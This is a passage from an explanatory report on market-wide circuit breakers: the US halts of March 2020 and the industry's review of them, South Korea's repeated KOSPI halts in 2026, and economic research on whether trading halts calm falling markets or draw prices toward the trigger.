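Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, so none stayed shut for more than about half an hour. Reopening was quickest on March 18. By then traders had been through three halts, and all the stocks had been trading for hours before this one, which made it easier to find a price.

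Limit up-limit down pauses soon stopped trading in some stocks again, mostly because their prices were rising too fast. March 16 had the most of these pauses. Exchange-traded funds were less likely to be paused if their exchange, like NYSE Arca, extended the reopening auction when it found no price within its preset range. Nasdaq had no such procedure after market-wide halts, but has since adopted one.

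The Working Group counted three S&P 500 stocks that had paused before the market-wide halt on March 9, one on March 18, and none on the other two days. SIFMA's proposed extra trigger would have required 25 paused stocks, so these halts did not test it.

The exchanges also fixed two problems with Level 3 in March 2020. In 2019, six years after the rule took effect, they were preparing their first drill for the morning after a Level 3 closure when they discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways. The second problem was that the processor for stocks listed outside Nasdaq would have rejected official closing prices after a Level 3 closure, because it treated them as trade messages and rejected trade messages from a stock's primary exchange during a halt. The exchanges tested the new reopening plan across the industry that September.

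### Futures stuck at 5 percent

Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen 5 percent overnight and hit CME's price limit. SPY, the largest exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, had no such limit and kept falling in the stock exchanges' early sessions.

The table gives the fund's average trading range before 9:30 a.m., meaning the distance between its highest and lowest prices.

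| Period | Range before the open |
|---|---|
| January 2020, average | 0.7 percent |
| February 24 to May 1, average without the four halt days | 3.9 percent |
| March 9 | 8.6 percent |
| March 12 | 7.9 percent |
| March 16 | 10.0 percent |
| March 18 | 4.5 percent |

On the three mornings when futures hit their limit, the fund's ranges were about twice as wide as on other turbulent days. The ranges don't measure the fall from the previous close, because the fund may have started the morning above or below it.

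On those mornings, traders wanted to know whether stocks would open 7 percent down and halt at once. Index futures are normally the best guide, because they are the most heavily traded product linked to the index. But with the futures stuck at their limit of 5 percent down, traders could not tell from them whether stocks were about to open 5 percent down or 10.

On October 12, 2020, CME raised the overnight limit for its main US stock index futures from 5 to 7 percent, as an industry task force had asked. A second overnight limit, of 3.5 percent, moves with the price. The earlier restart of futures during a halt took effect the same day.

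The wider limit solves only part of the problem. When futures are stuck at 7 percent, traders can now tell that a halt is likely at the open, but not whether the market is heading for a fall of 8 percent or 13. On a night like the one before March 16, futures might well get stuck again.

### Halting minutes after the open

Three of the halts began within six minutes of the open, and the task force had to decide whether halting trading that early made sense. SEC staff had asked for the group in late 2019, and it had planned to review the rule generally. Instead, it spent the spring and early summer of 2020 studying the March halts, in ten meetings of about 45 people each.

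Several task force members had doubts about the rule after March 9. The task force considered starting the rule at 9:45 a.m., or setting a higher trigger for roughly the first 15 minutes of trading. It also considered treating a 7 percent overnight fall in futures as if Level 1 had already been reached, so that stocks would not halt until they had fallen 13 percent.

There is a good case for some change of this kind. The SEC wants halts to give traders time to assess conditions, but on these mornings traders had been watching prices fall all night. A halt one second after the open also interrupts the opening auctions, which collect orders to find a fair price. James Angel made a related argument in 2016, when he proposed measuring falls from the day's opening price.

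The task force decided not to change the rule. The first 15 minutes of trading are often the most volatile of the day, and it did not want to reduce investors' protection then. It also worried about technical failures at the open, and about serious news breaking a minute before it, which investors would not have had overnight to consider. Members who had doubted the early halts came to value a simple rule that everyone now knew.

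The worry about late news is the strongest of these reasons, because an exemption for the first 15 minutes would also apply on that morning. Familiarity is a weaker reason because it could be used to oppose almost any change.

A later start might have made little difference. The index closed 7.6, 9.5 and 12 percent down on the three days, so it must have been below the 7 percent trigger at some point after 9:45. Unless that happened only after 3:25 p.m., trading would still have halted later in the day. A first trigger at 13 percent would have prevented all three halts.

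### The industry's verdict

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges for a fuller study, and the Working Group delivered it on March 31, 2021. The group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility", without causing harm. It recommended keeping the S&P 500 as the reference index, along with the three triggers and the 15-minute halts. It also found no sign that the 7 percent trigger had drawn prices toward it, a point economists dispute.

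The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. The exchanges were judging rules they had written and systems they ran, and the advisers' firms traded in those markets. The members and advisers knew the systems better than any outsider could, and they reported the late futures halts and the cancelled options trades frankly. But hardly anyone in the group stood to gain from finding that the rule had failed. The earlier task force had also decided to propose changes only where it saw a clear defect, which favored the existing rule.

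The evidence that the halts calmed trading is weaker than the verdict suggests. The group measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices changed from one second to the next. These changes were unusually large on the halt days and shrank soon after trading resumed. However, three of the halts came at the open, and the task force had argued that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile, so prices would probably have settled somewhat by 9:50 even without a halt.

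The group's summary also overstates how far volatility fell. According to the summary, volatility settled near the levels of January 2020, a calm month. In the detailed analysis, that was true mainly of exchange-traded funds, and volatility in general settled near the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

The group also checked whether the halts had driven traders away. Reopening auctions were smaller than ordinary opening auctions, but many stocks had already had an opening auction that morning. For the three morning halts, the two auctions together were close in size to the average opening auction in January. This is decent evidence that liquidity did not vanish, but it doesn't show that the halts attracted buyers. One might also have expected more volume than in January, given how many people wanted to trade in March.

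Market makers took part in the reopening auctions. The group could not identify their trades directly, so it looked at trades that firms made with their own money. These trades made up a smaller share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions, but their share generally grew from one morning halt to the next. The five most active firms usually accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions. A restart therefore depends heavily on a few firms, and it could go worse in a crisis that put one of them in trouble.

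March 18 is the most revealing of the four days because the market had been open for more than three hours before it halted. Prices were more volatile than usual in the last minutes before the halt, but between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m. the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. Brady's panel had wanted planned halts to replace imminent breakdowns, and there is little sign that the market was about to break down on March 18. The halt is easier to defend as time for traders to think, but nobody can observe how that afternoon would have gone without it.

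### The rule since 2020

The current market-wide rule was a pilot for almost ten years. In 2012 the SEC tied it to the pilot of the limit up-limit down pause, which became permanent in April 2019. The exchanges then extended the market-wide pilot to October 2019, and then twice more by a year each time. According to an SEC notice, the NYSE applied on July 2, 2021 to make the rule permanent and adopted the Working Group's conclusions. The SEC approved the permanent rule in 2022.

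The yearly tests for important trading firms also grew out of the Working Group's study. The information processors were already running four tests a year, and each exchange had to join at least two, but most firms did not have to take part. Only the NYSE had required its key firms to join one a year, starting in 2018. The Working Group wanted every exchange to require the same of its key firms. It also wanted firms to confirm that they could process the messages that stop and restart trading, and could send orders normally after a halt.

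No fall has triggered a halt since March 2020. The S&P 500 came closest in April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It closed 5.97 percent down on April 4, according to *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Six days later it was briefly down 5.1 percent, and investingLive's *The plummet in the S&P 500 puts circuit breakers in play* (2025) reminded traders of the 7 percent threshold for a Level 1 halt.

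The worst day since then was November 5, 2026, when the index closed 4.36 percent down. At its low of 7,350 it was down 4.40 percent, still 200 points above Level 1. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described worries that expensive borrowing would slow the construction of AI data centers and that AI stocks were in a bubble. Democratic victories in the midterm elections two days earlier had also raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in that construction. Two weeks later the index fell 3.7 percent in a day (Troise and Veiga, *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, 2026).

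The November 5 fall was much steeper among technology companies. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, lost 9.3 percent and pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other stock. The technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 closed down 6.36 percent. The Working Group had considered using that index as the reference value but preferred the S&P 500, partly because the Nasdaq-100 includes only companies listed on Nasdaq. If the Nasdaq-100 had been the reference value, a sell-off led by one industry would have brought the market within two-thirds of a percentage point of a halt. Using the broader S&P 500 makes such halts less likely, although the largest AI companies now have considerable weight in it too.

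### Longer trading hours

The rule does not apply before 9:30 a.m., and much of the fall before three of the four halts had happened overnight. As stock trading expands toward 24 hours a day, more of a crash could take place before 9:30, and a halt at that time would stop a market that had been trading all night.

The wide price bands planned for night trading could also bring back the mismatch of March 2020. If prices fell sharply overnight, stocks could again keep falling after futures hit their limit.

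Starting the rule earlier would be hard. Many of the 500 stocks may trade rarely at night, so an index based on their latest prices could be badly out of date. Futures trade more actively, but the Working Group had already rejected them as a reference value. Their overnight limit also equals the Level 1 trigger, so they could show that the market had reached Level 1 but could never fall far enough to show that it had reached Level 2.

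A Level 3 halt closes the market only until the first session of the next trading day. If exchanges count a session that opens at 9:00 p.m. as the start of the next trading day, a Level 3 halt at 3:00 p.m. would last six hours.

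## South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea's main stock market halted trading on eleven days between March 4 and November 6, 2026. Each time, the KOSPI, the index of the Korea Exchange's main market, had fallen 8 percent from its previous close, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. The current US rule has halted trading on only four days since 2013. Korea is therefore the best place to study what happens to a halt rule when its first tier is used often, though so far almost all the evidence comes from news reports.

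### The Korean rule

The exchange describes three tiers in Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*.

| Tier | Fall from previous close | Further condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 percent | None | 20-minute halt |
| Second | 15 percent | Index 1 percent below its level when the first halt began | 20-minute halt |
| Third | 20 percent | Index 1 percent below its level when the second halt began | Market closes for the day |

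Each tier can take effect at most once a day. The first two don't apply in the last 40 minutes of trading, from 2:50 p.m. Seoul time, while the third applies until the close.

In South Korea, a fall must last a full minute to trigger a halt, whereas in the United States a single reading of the index is enough. The Korean rule prevents a halt over a plunge that reverses within seconds, but it also lets people trade for another minute in a real collapse.

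The further condition keeps one steep drop from setting off two halts in a row. Suppose the index closed at 5,000 and then fell so fast that it was at 4,240, more than 15 percent down, when the first halt began. Without the condition, the second tier could halt trading again a minute after it resumed. The condition requires the index to fall to about 4,200 first.

During a Korean halt, traders may cancel orders but may not enter new ones, so for 20 minutes the list of waiting orders can only shrink. The NYSE accepts new orders throughout its halts. In Korea, buyers can enter orders again after the halt, and the exchange matches orders at a single price for the first ten minutes, according to NewsTomato (2026), a business news site. Continuous trading therefore resumes about half an hour after the halt began. If the third tier closes the market, traders cannot cancel orders either.

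A milder measure, the sidecar, usually takes effect before a circuit breaker does. It suspends program trading (computerized orders for baskets of stocks) for five minutes when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have been down at least 5 percent for a minute (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). Other trading continues. The NYSE once had a five-minute sidecar too.

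KOSDAQ, the exchange's second market, lists many technology companies. Its circuit breaker is based on its own index, so a fall in one market does not halt the other.

### Eleven halts in eight months

Most of the times and causes below come from same-day reports in The Korea Times. Those for July 7 come from Yang (2026), writing for the news agency Newspim.

| Date | Halt began | News behind the fall |
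|---|---|---|
| March 4 | About 11:20 a.m. | A rout already under way |
| March 9 | 10:31 a.m. | US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran; oil above $100 |
| June 8 | Shortly after the open | Slump in US chip stocks; strong US jobs report |
| June 23 | 2:33 p.m. | Foreign investors selling large technology stocks |
| June 26 | About 12:10 p.m. | Profit-taking in technology stocks |
| July 7 | 1:51 p.m. | Chip stocks; foreign selling |
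| July 13 | 1:28 p.m. | US and Iranian strikes over the Strait of Hormuz |
| July 28 | 10:13 a.m. | Doubts about heavy spending on AI |
| July 29 | 12:31 p.m. | The same doubts |
| October 15 | 12:38 p.m. | US inflation; doubts about returns on AI spending |
| November 6 | 9:03 a.m. | Fear that US election results would slow data center construction |

Yoon (2026), reporting for the Korean site iNews24, counted eleven halts, which matches the dates, but English-language reports often give the total as ten. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), a story from the news agency Yonhap, called the November halt the tenth of the year. Yonhap had miscounted in July, when it described both the July 13 and July 28 halts as the seventh.

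No further KOSPI halt was reported in the rest of November. On November 23 the index was down 5.11 percent late in the morning, and the sidecar took effect for the second trading day in a row.

Halts were very rare before 2026. NewsTomato's *코스피, 7000선 붕괴…서킷브레이커 발동* (2026) described the July 13 halt as the KOSPI's thirteenth ever and seventh of 2026, which leaves six in all earlier years. Two of those six came in March 2020, as Oh reported at the time in *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Plunge Over 8%*. Almost two-thirds of all halts in the rule's history fell within eight months of 2026, and seven of them came between June 8 and July 29.

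The KOSPI never reached the second tier. All eleven halts were first-tier halts on separate days, and the running count includes no others.

The two markets sometimes halted minutes apart. On July 29, KOSDAQ halted at 12:19 p.m. and the KOSPI market 12 minutes later. On October 15, the gap was 15 minutes. Both times, the KOSPI market reached its trigger while KOSDAQ was still closed. KOSDAQ's closure may have pushed sellers into the KOSPI market, but the same bad news was affecting both, and two days are too few to separate the explanations. July 28 and 29 were the first time both markets had halted on two days in a row, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026).

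### What happened on June 23

The circuit breaker went off once on June 23, in one market and at the first tier. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* mistakenly reported that it had gone off twice.

The KOSPI market cannot have halted a second time that day. The first halt began at 2:33:43 p.m. and ended 20 minutes later, at 2:53:43. The second tier had switched off at 2:50, 40 minutes before the regular session ends at 3:30. After that, only a 20 percent fall could have stopped trading again, and the index fell about 10 percent.

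KOSDAQ did not halt either. Lee (2026) mentioned only a sidecar there in a Newsway report at 3:08 p.m., and by then KOSDAQ's first two tiers had switched off, as they also do 40 minutes before the close. The Jerusalem Post may have counted a sidecar as a halt. Yonhap called that day's halt the fourth of the year and the next one, three days later, the fifth.

### Prices after the halts

News reports give later prices for seven of the eleven days. Every figure is a fall from the previous close.

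| Date | When the halt began | Later that day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 8.11 percent | 7.87 percent at 11:23 a.m. |
| June 23 | 8.07 percent | About 10 percent for the day |
| June 26 | Just over 8 percent | Between 5 and 6 percent at the close |
| July 7 | Just over 8 percent | 4.91 percent at the close |
| July 13 | 8.08 percent | Nearly 9 percent at the close |
| October 15 | 8.00 percent | 7.57 percent at the close |
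| November 6 | Just over 8 percent | 7.79 percent at 9:48 a.m. |

The outcomes vary too much to support either side of the argument about halts. After the July 7 halt, the market recovered more than three percentage points that afternoon, according to the financial daily Edaily (2026). Six days later, after a halt at almost the same time of day, the market closed near its low for the day, Edaily reported.

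Some recoveries took a day or two. The index climbed back to 9,000 on June 24 and 25, about 7 percent above its level at the June 23 halt (Kim, 2026, Segye Ilbo). On June 26 it fell far enough to trigger another halt. If the June 23 halt gave investors time to reach a considered view of what Korean companies were worth, they changed it within three days.

The November 6 halt was the most abrupt of the eleven. The KOSPI opened 2.24 percent down, and trading halted three minutes later. Because the index had to stay below the threshold for a minute before the halt, it must have lost almost six percentage points in about two minutes. The sidecar came after the halt that day, at about 9:34. That was roughly a minute after continuous trading should have resumed, so the futures were probably still more than 5 percent down when trading restarted.

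To learn whether the halts helped, researchers would need to compare these days with similar days when the index fell 6 or 7 percent but did not reach the trigger. The market is volatile enough that there should be some such days. No one has yet published such a study of the 2026 halts.

### Whether traders got used to them

The sidecar became routine. By July 16, it had gone off 37 times on the KOSPI market, already a record for a full year, according to Seong (2026) in the newspaper Financial News. Investors joked about it, and according to a calendar passed around an online forum, only three trading days in July had gone by without a sidecar or a halt.

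This is harder to say of the halts themselves. After the tenth halt, on October 15, Lee (2026) wrote in the Electronic Times, a technology newspaper, that small investors were increasingly anxious and could not decide whether to sell. But they were upset about their losses, and might have felt the same if the market had fallen 8 percent without a halt. Officials did not treat the day as routine either. NewsTomato (2026) reported that the Financial Services Commission, the government's financial regulator, had no emergency meeting planned that morning. After both markets halted, it called one for 2:30 p.m., with its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, presiding.

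Buyers seem to have become scarcer, which may matter more than whether anyone was surprised. By about 3 p.m. on June 23, individual investors had bought a net 7.2 trillion won of stock, more than the 4.5 trillion won that foreigners had sold. On October 15 foreigners sold a net 3.6 trillion won, and individuals bought only 1.3 trillion, according to Yoon (2026). The newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that the market lost more than 410 trillion won in value that day, and judged that individuals had less capacity left to support prices. Many of them had presumably bought during earlier falls and lost money. A halt meant to give buyers time to appear does little good if they have run out of cash. The trading figures are totals for the day, though, so they don't show who bought just after a halt.

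Familiarity could also make a halt work better, as it seemed to in the United States in March 2020. A Korean trader who has seen the market reopen ten times has less reason to fear being trapped, and so less reason to rush to sell as the index's loss nears 8 percent. Comparing order records from March and October would show whether that rush grew or shrank. Until somebody does that analysis, we can only guess whether frequent halts become more or less effective.

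### Whether 8 percent still marks an emergency

South Korea's 8 percent trigger halted the market about once every three weeks between early March and early November, so reaching it is no longer exceptional. The SEC expected the first US trigger, which is lower at 7 percent, to be reached about once every four years. A trigger set as a percentage does not adjust when the market's ordinary daily swings get larger.

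The argument for leaving the trigger unchanged is that an 8 percent loss harms investors as much in a volatile year as in a calm one. Someone who bought with borrowed money faces the same margin call whether the fall is the first of the year or the tenth. A 20-minute halt is also a minor disruption, far smaller than the early closures that discredited China's rule.

Brady's panel had a narrower idea of an emergency, which was a market about to stop working on its own. Reports of the Korean halts describe heavy selling, mostly of chip stocks, rather than jammed order systems or firms waiting to be paid. By the panel's standard, few if any of the eleven days look like emergencies, although journalists writing within an hour of a halt might well miss trouble at a clearinghouse.

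A fall in the KOSPI can also reflect trouble in one industry more than in the whole market. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, led most of these declines. On October 15 they lost 9.5 and 11.1 percent, while the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics gained 5.5 percent and the bank group KB Financial lost only 1.6 percent. The halt stopped trading in all four. A higher trigger would not fix this problem. A broader reference value might, but the KOSPI already covers the exchange's entire main market, of which the chipmakers are a very large part.

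The rule made no provision for a longer decline. The index closed at 9,114.55 on June 22 and stood at 4,211 on the morning of November 23, a loss of more than half in five months. Eight of the eleven halts came during that slide. Because the count restarts every morning, the market never got near the tier that would have closed it for the day.

Neither the exchange nor the Financial Services Commission has published an evaluation of the rule's performance in 2026, and no proposal to move the triggers has gained public attention. Politicians argued about what was driving the selling. In July, according to a headline in Edaily, the governing party wanted to review leveraged products tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, and the opposition wanted to abolish them. A fund that promises twice a stock's daily return has to sell after the stock falls to keep its borrowing in proportion to its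 assets, much as portfolio insurers had to sell in 1987.

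## Whether halts calm a falling market or speed its fall

Prices rose after some of South Korea's halts in 2026 and fell after others, but neither outcome shows whether a halt helped. People have long judged trading curbs by the next price move. On July 23, 1990, US markets triggered some of the smaller curbs introduced after the 1987 crash, and newspapers reported that the curbs had worked. Moser (1990), in *Circuit breakers*, pointed out that newspapers apparently drew this conclusion because the Dow rose 60 points afterwards.

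A proper test would compare a day when trading halted with the same day without circuit breakers. It would also have to cover the hours before the halt, because traders know the triggers in advance and may act on them while prices are still falling. Nobody can run that test on a real market, so economists have built models of how traders might respond to a trigger and studied the few days when US prices came near one.

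### Why a stop might bring buyers back

One argument for halts rests on the idea that buyers stay away when they can't tell what price they will get. Suppose a fund thinks a stock is worth $50 and the last trade was at $44. If the fund sends a market order while the price is moving several dollars a minute, it may pay $51. If it leaves a limit order at $44, a seller may fill it just after bad news has cut the stock's value to $40. So the fund waits, and without its order the price falls further.

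*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) uses two models to show how a crash can occur when neither market orders nor limit orders let traders take account of everything they would need to know for the market to reach the right price. The larger the wave of orders, the further prices can stray. A well-designed halt may help by giving traders time to find out how much selling there is, and the reopening auction then gives buyers and sellers a single price.

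This is a good description of October 1987, when traders didn't know whether their orders had gone through, but a poorer one of October 1997 or March 2020, when order systems were working.

The argument also depends on traders learning something useful during the halt. According to IEX, the public price stream carries almost no updates during a US market-wide halt, while most of the exchanges' own data feeds stay as detailed as usual. Firms that buy those feeds can watch orders build up, but investors who rely on the public stream mostly can't. Since October 2020, futures have restarted early, so everyone gets at least one price before stocks reopen.

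A more practical argument for halts doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind about prices. In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a 2020 essay for a finance center at MIT, Kodres argued that a halt lets trading systems catch up. It also lets a clearinghouse check that its members can pay and collect more margin from them. Kodres thought that any hint of trouble carrying out orders would add mistrust to the panic, and that the two together could do more damage than the fall in prices.

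### Why a trigger might bring sellers forward

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) makes the standard argument against halts, that they cause a magnet effect. Investors trade early to avoid being locked out, and their orders crowd together, which can make price swings larger.

US regulators insisted on coordinated halts so that sellers could not escape to another exchange while one was closed. The paper also models a coordinated halt, which stops both a main market and a smaller one. In the model, some traders still move to the smaller market before the halt, which takes liquidity away from the main one.

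Investors may also hurry to sell before others do. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes a market in which investors may suddenly need cash, either now or later. A market maker will buy whatever they sell, but it pays less as its stock of shares grows, so late sellers get worse prices. Some investors therefore sell early in case they need cash later. If that need never arises, the early sales were a waste, much like withdrawals from a bank that was never going to fail.

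If a regulator could identify these precautionary sellers, it would halt only their trading. Because it can't, the best trigger depends on why people are probably selling. If many are likely to need cash now, the trigger should be loose enough to let them trade. If people are fairly likely to need cash later, many will sell as a precaution, and a tight trigger can contain that selling.

A circuit breaker that triggers after a small fall can backfire when traders might need cash later but probably won't. The halt stops the price from falling far, which limits how much early sellers can lose and makes selling early worthwhile for more people. Bongaerts and colleagues thought this fitted the failure of China's circuit breaker. To a regulator, all these situations look the same on a price chart.

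### A model with two investors

Chen and colleagues worked out in more detail how a trigger can affect prices, first in a 2017 draft and then in a 2024 *Journal of Finance* paper. The numbers below come from the draft.

The model covers one trading day, at the end of which a single stock makes one payment. News moves the expected payment up or down, with a daily standard deviation of 3 percent. Of the two investors, the optimist is right about the stock's prospects and starts with 90 percent of the wealth. The pessimist expects growth over the day to be two percentage points lower. Because they disagree, the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock.

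The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the size of the trigger. With α at 0.05, a stock that opens at 100 stops trading at 95. The US rule measures falls from the previous close, but the draft treats this difference as unimportant.

Without a circuit breaker, the price S is a kind of average of what the stock is worth to each investor:

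1/S = w₁/V₁ + w₂/V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the optimist's and the pessimist's valuations, and w₁ and w₂ are their shares of total wealth. Suppose a quarter of the day has passed and the news points to a payment of 100. The optimist values the stock at about 100. The pessimist values it at about 98.5, because three-quarters of the two-point shortfall he expects is still to come. If the optimist holds 90 percent of the wealth, the price is about 99.85.

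If the market is about to close at that moment, the price drops to 98.5, the pessimist's valuation. Once trading stops, nobody can adjust their holdings until the payment arrives, and by then the size of the payment could have changed by almost any amount. A fall could ruin an investor who had borrowed to buy stock, and a rise could ruin a short seller, who has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back. Under the standard assumption that both investors in the model have logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so neither will accept any risk of it.

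The optimist therefore has to sell enough stock to repay all loans before the closure. The only possible buyer is the pessimist, who must put all of their wealth into the stock for the market to balance. The pessimist will do so only at a price they consider fair, so their view determines the price even if they have very little of the money.

The optimist anticipates the closure and starts selling before the price reaches the trigger. Bad news then lowers the price both because the expected payment is smaller and because the closure is more likely. The table shows the result.

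| Time of day | Daily volatility at the trigger, with the rule | Daily volatility without the rule | Largest cut in price due to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter gone | 6 percent | Up to 3.2 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Three quarters gone | 4.5 percent | About 3 percent | 0.3 percent |

The effect is weaker late in the day because the closure would trap investors for less time.

Higher volatility also makes the market more likely to reach the trigger, and the draft defines the magnet effect as this increase in likelihood. For a given price, it compares the chance of hitting the trigger within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes with and without the rule. The rule raises that chance, and the difference grows as the price approaches the trigger. The difference disappears just above the trigger, because a hit is almost certain there either way.

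Counterintuitively, volatility near the trigger rises more when the pessimist has less money. A pessimist with little money hardly affects the price early in the day, so the price has further to fall when that investor's valuation comes to determine it.

The rule does make the worst days milder. Daily price ranges above 6.5 percent become less common, and ranges between 4.5 and 6.5 percent become more common. Chen and colleagues noted that a narrower range could reduce forced selling by investors who face margin calls during the day.

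### What the model leaves out

The halt in this model lasts until the end of the day, so it is much closer to the US Level 3 or China's second tier than to Level 1, whose 15-minute halt takes up less than 4 percent of a US trading day. The effect in the model shrinks when less of the day is left, so a short halt should have a much weaker pull, unless traders expect a longer one to follow. Traders expected this in New York in October 1997, when nearly every firm felt the pull of the second trigger.

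The model also assumes a market without flaws, in which everyone has the same information, every order goes through, and nobody sells just because others might. Greenwald and Stein saw halts as a remedy for faulty trading mechanisms, and Brady's panel saw them as a remedy for jammed systems and rumors of failed clearinghouses. A model without these problems can be used to measure the harm a halt does, but it leaves out most of the intended benefits. The 2017 draft acknowledges this and presents the model as a base to which others could add such flaws.

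Even the harm depends on a technical assumption that the stock could lose almost all its value while the market is closed. In a second version, the draft limits the payment, which starts at 1, to a final value between 0.51 and 1.95, so the optimist can safely keep some borrowed money in the stock during a closure.

The results are much the same when the optimist starts with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but they reverse at 90 percent. The optimist can then hold the entire market with a little borrowing, and the closure mainly restricts the pessimist's short selling, so the rule raises the price and makes it steadier. The figures in the table above also assume a 90 percent share, so in that case the harm depends on how far investors think prices could fall while they cannot trade.

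According to a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, a circuit breaker can leave investors worse off overall if they trade mainly to share risk, and better off if they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, because a closed market keeps mistaken investors from losing more money. This protection is tiny in the main example in the paper's draft. The optimist, who is right, ends the day with an average of 90.36 percent of the wealth with a circuit breaker and 90.43 percent without one.

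### Prices on the way to a trigger

Chen and colleagues then tested the model on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, they measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment and checked whether trading changed as that distance shrank. This let them use days without a halt as well as the four days that had one.

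As the market approached a trigger, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume grew. All of this agrees with the model, but falling markets are usually volatile even without a circuit breaker. Stronger evidence for the model is that volatility rose faster the closer the market came to the trigger.

There is little evidence about what happens very close to the trigger. Between April 2013 and March 2020, the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6 percent below its previous close. The three morning halts of March 2020 came after a combined total of about ten minutes of regular trading. The March 18 halt was the only one that month to come after hours of trading. The results close to the trigger must therefore depend heavily on a few days in an exceptional month.

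The 3:25 p.m. cutoff for Level 1 and 2 halts could provide a cleaner test. If the Level 1 trigger unsettles prices, a market down 6 percent should behave differently at 3:20 than at 3:30. But there are few such afternoons, and trading always changes as the close approaches.

The exchanges' own research, by contrast, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the four halts of March 2020, which the researchers considered inconsistent with panic or a magnet effect. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, summarizes the study. The federation's research staff used detailed trading records for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and for companies just outside it.

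The fall in aggressive trading is evidence against a rush to sell before the halt, since rushing sellers would probably have traded more aggressively. But a magnet effect can also come from buyers pulling back. Goldstein and Kavajecz found that in October 1997, traders canceled large buy orders as the market approached the first trigger. Buyers who hold back also trade less aggressively, so the fall doesn't rule out this kind of magnet effect.

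The two studies may both be right. One covers seven years of trading in index futures, and the other covers smaller companies' stocks around four halts. Traders who want to sell the whole market quickly are much more likely to use futures, so a rush to sell could appear there but be hard to see in smaller companies' stocks.

Their authors' interests also differ. The federation is the exchanges' industry group, and its chief executive used the results to argue that US circuit breakers are adequately designed. The 2024 paper has four authors. Three work at universities, and the fourth, Anton Petukhov, works at the investment firm Citadel, according to a copy of the journal's author note on Longterm Wiki. All four declared no conflicts of interest.

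There are many more cases in Europe, although they involve single stocks. Clapham (2018), *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two major exchanges. Trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility gradually declined as prices neared the limit. Prices had even begun to rise again before interruptions caused by a fall.

Some of the limits in Clapham's data were public and others were secret. Traders can rush to trade before a limit is reached only if they know about it, so a magnet effect should appear mainly at the public limits, but the results were the same for both. This is one of the better tests of the magnet effect, but a brief halt in one stock gives traders much less to fear than a market-wide halt, because they can still sell other stocks or index futures to reduce their risk.

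Sifat and Mohamad (2020) reviewed the wider research in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* and found mixed results, which they attributed partly to method. Many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what happened in the last minutes before a halt. Exchanges also have very different rules, and most studies had to use single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are rare.

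### What a further fall can show

The MWCB Working Group inferred from March 2020 that the 7 percent trigger had not drawn prices toward it, because the index kept falling after trading resumed.

This inference is weak because the magnet effect concerns how quickly and how often prices reach a trigger, not whether they stay there. After a Level 1 halt, Level 1 can't take effect again that day, so traders no longer have a reason to rush to trade before it. News can then push prices lower whether or not traders rushed before the halt. During China's 2016 market closures, prices also kept falling after the first halt, and regulators there blamed a magnet effect.

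On three of the four days, the index closed more than 7 percent down, so it would probably have reached that level without any rule. A magnet effect could have made the halt come sooner on those days, but it is unlikely to have caused a halt that would otherwise not have happened.

March 18 is less clear, because the index closed only 5.2 percent down. After the halt it fell further, to almost 10 percent below the previous close, which suggests that selling pressure was strong enough to push it past 7 percent anyway. But the halt might have contributed to that later selling.

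Researchers looking for a magnet effect need to study the minutes before the trigger. Kodres did this shortly after the halts and thought that the falls had accelerated as they neared 7 percent. Kodres concluded that the halts had slowed the selling without ending it, and that a magnet effect was at work. But acceleration alone does not prove a magnet effect, since bad news can arrive in bursts and margin calls can add to the selling.

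### Trading after a halt

The World Federation of Exchanges' study found that conditions generally improved after the March 2020 halts. Returns became steadier, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. However, the study compares the minutes after each halt with the minutes before it, when prices were falling fast enough to trigger the halt. Some improvement is likely after any extreme moment, and the three morning halts came when trading settles anyway.

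The study's comparison of companies inside and outside the S&P 500 can't solve this problem, because trading in both groups halted at the same time. It shows only whether index membership made a difference, and the researchers found that it didn't.

However, the federation also found that firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock. This may be due more to the circumstances than to the rule, because a market-wide halt happens only when almost everything is falling, which leaves these firms few ways to reduce their own risk.

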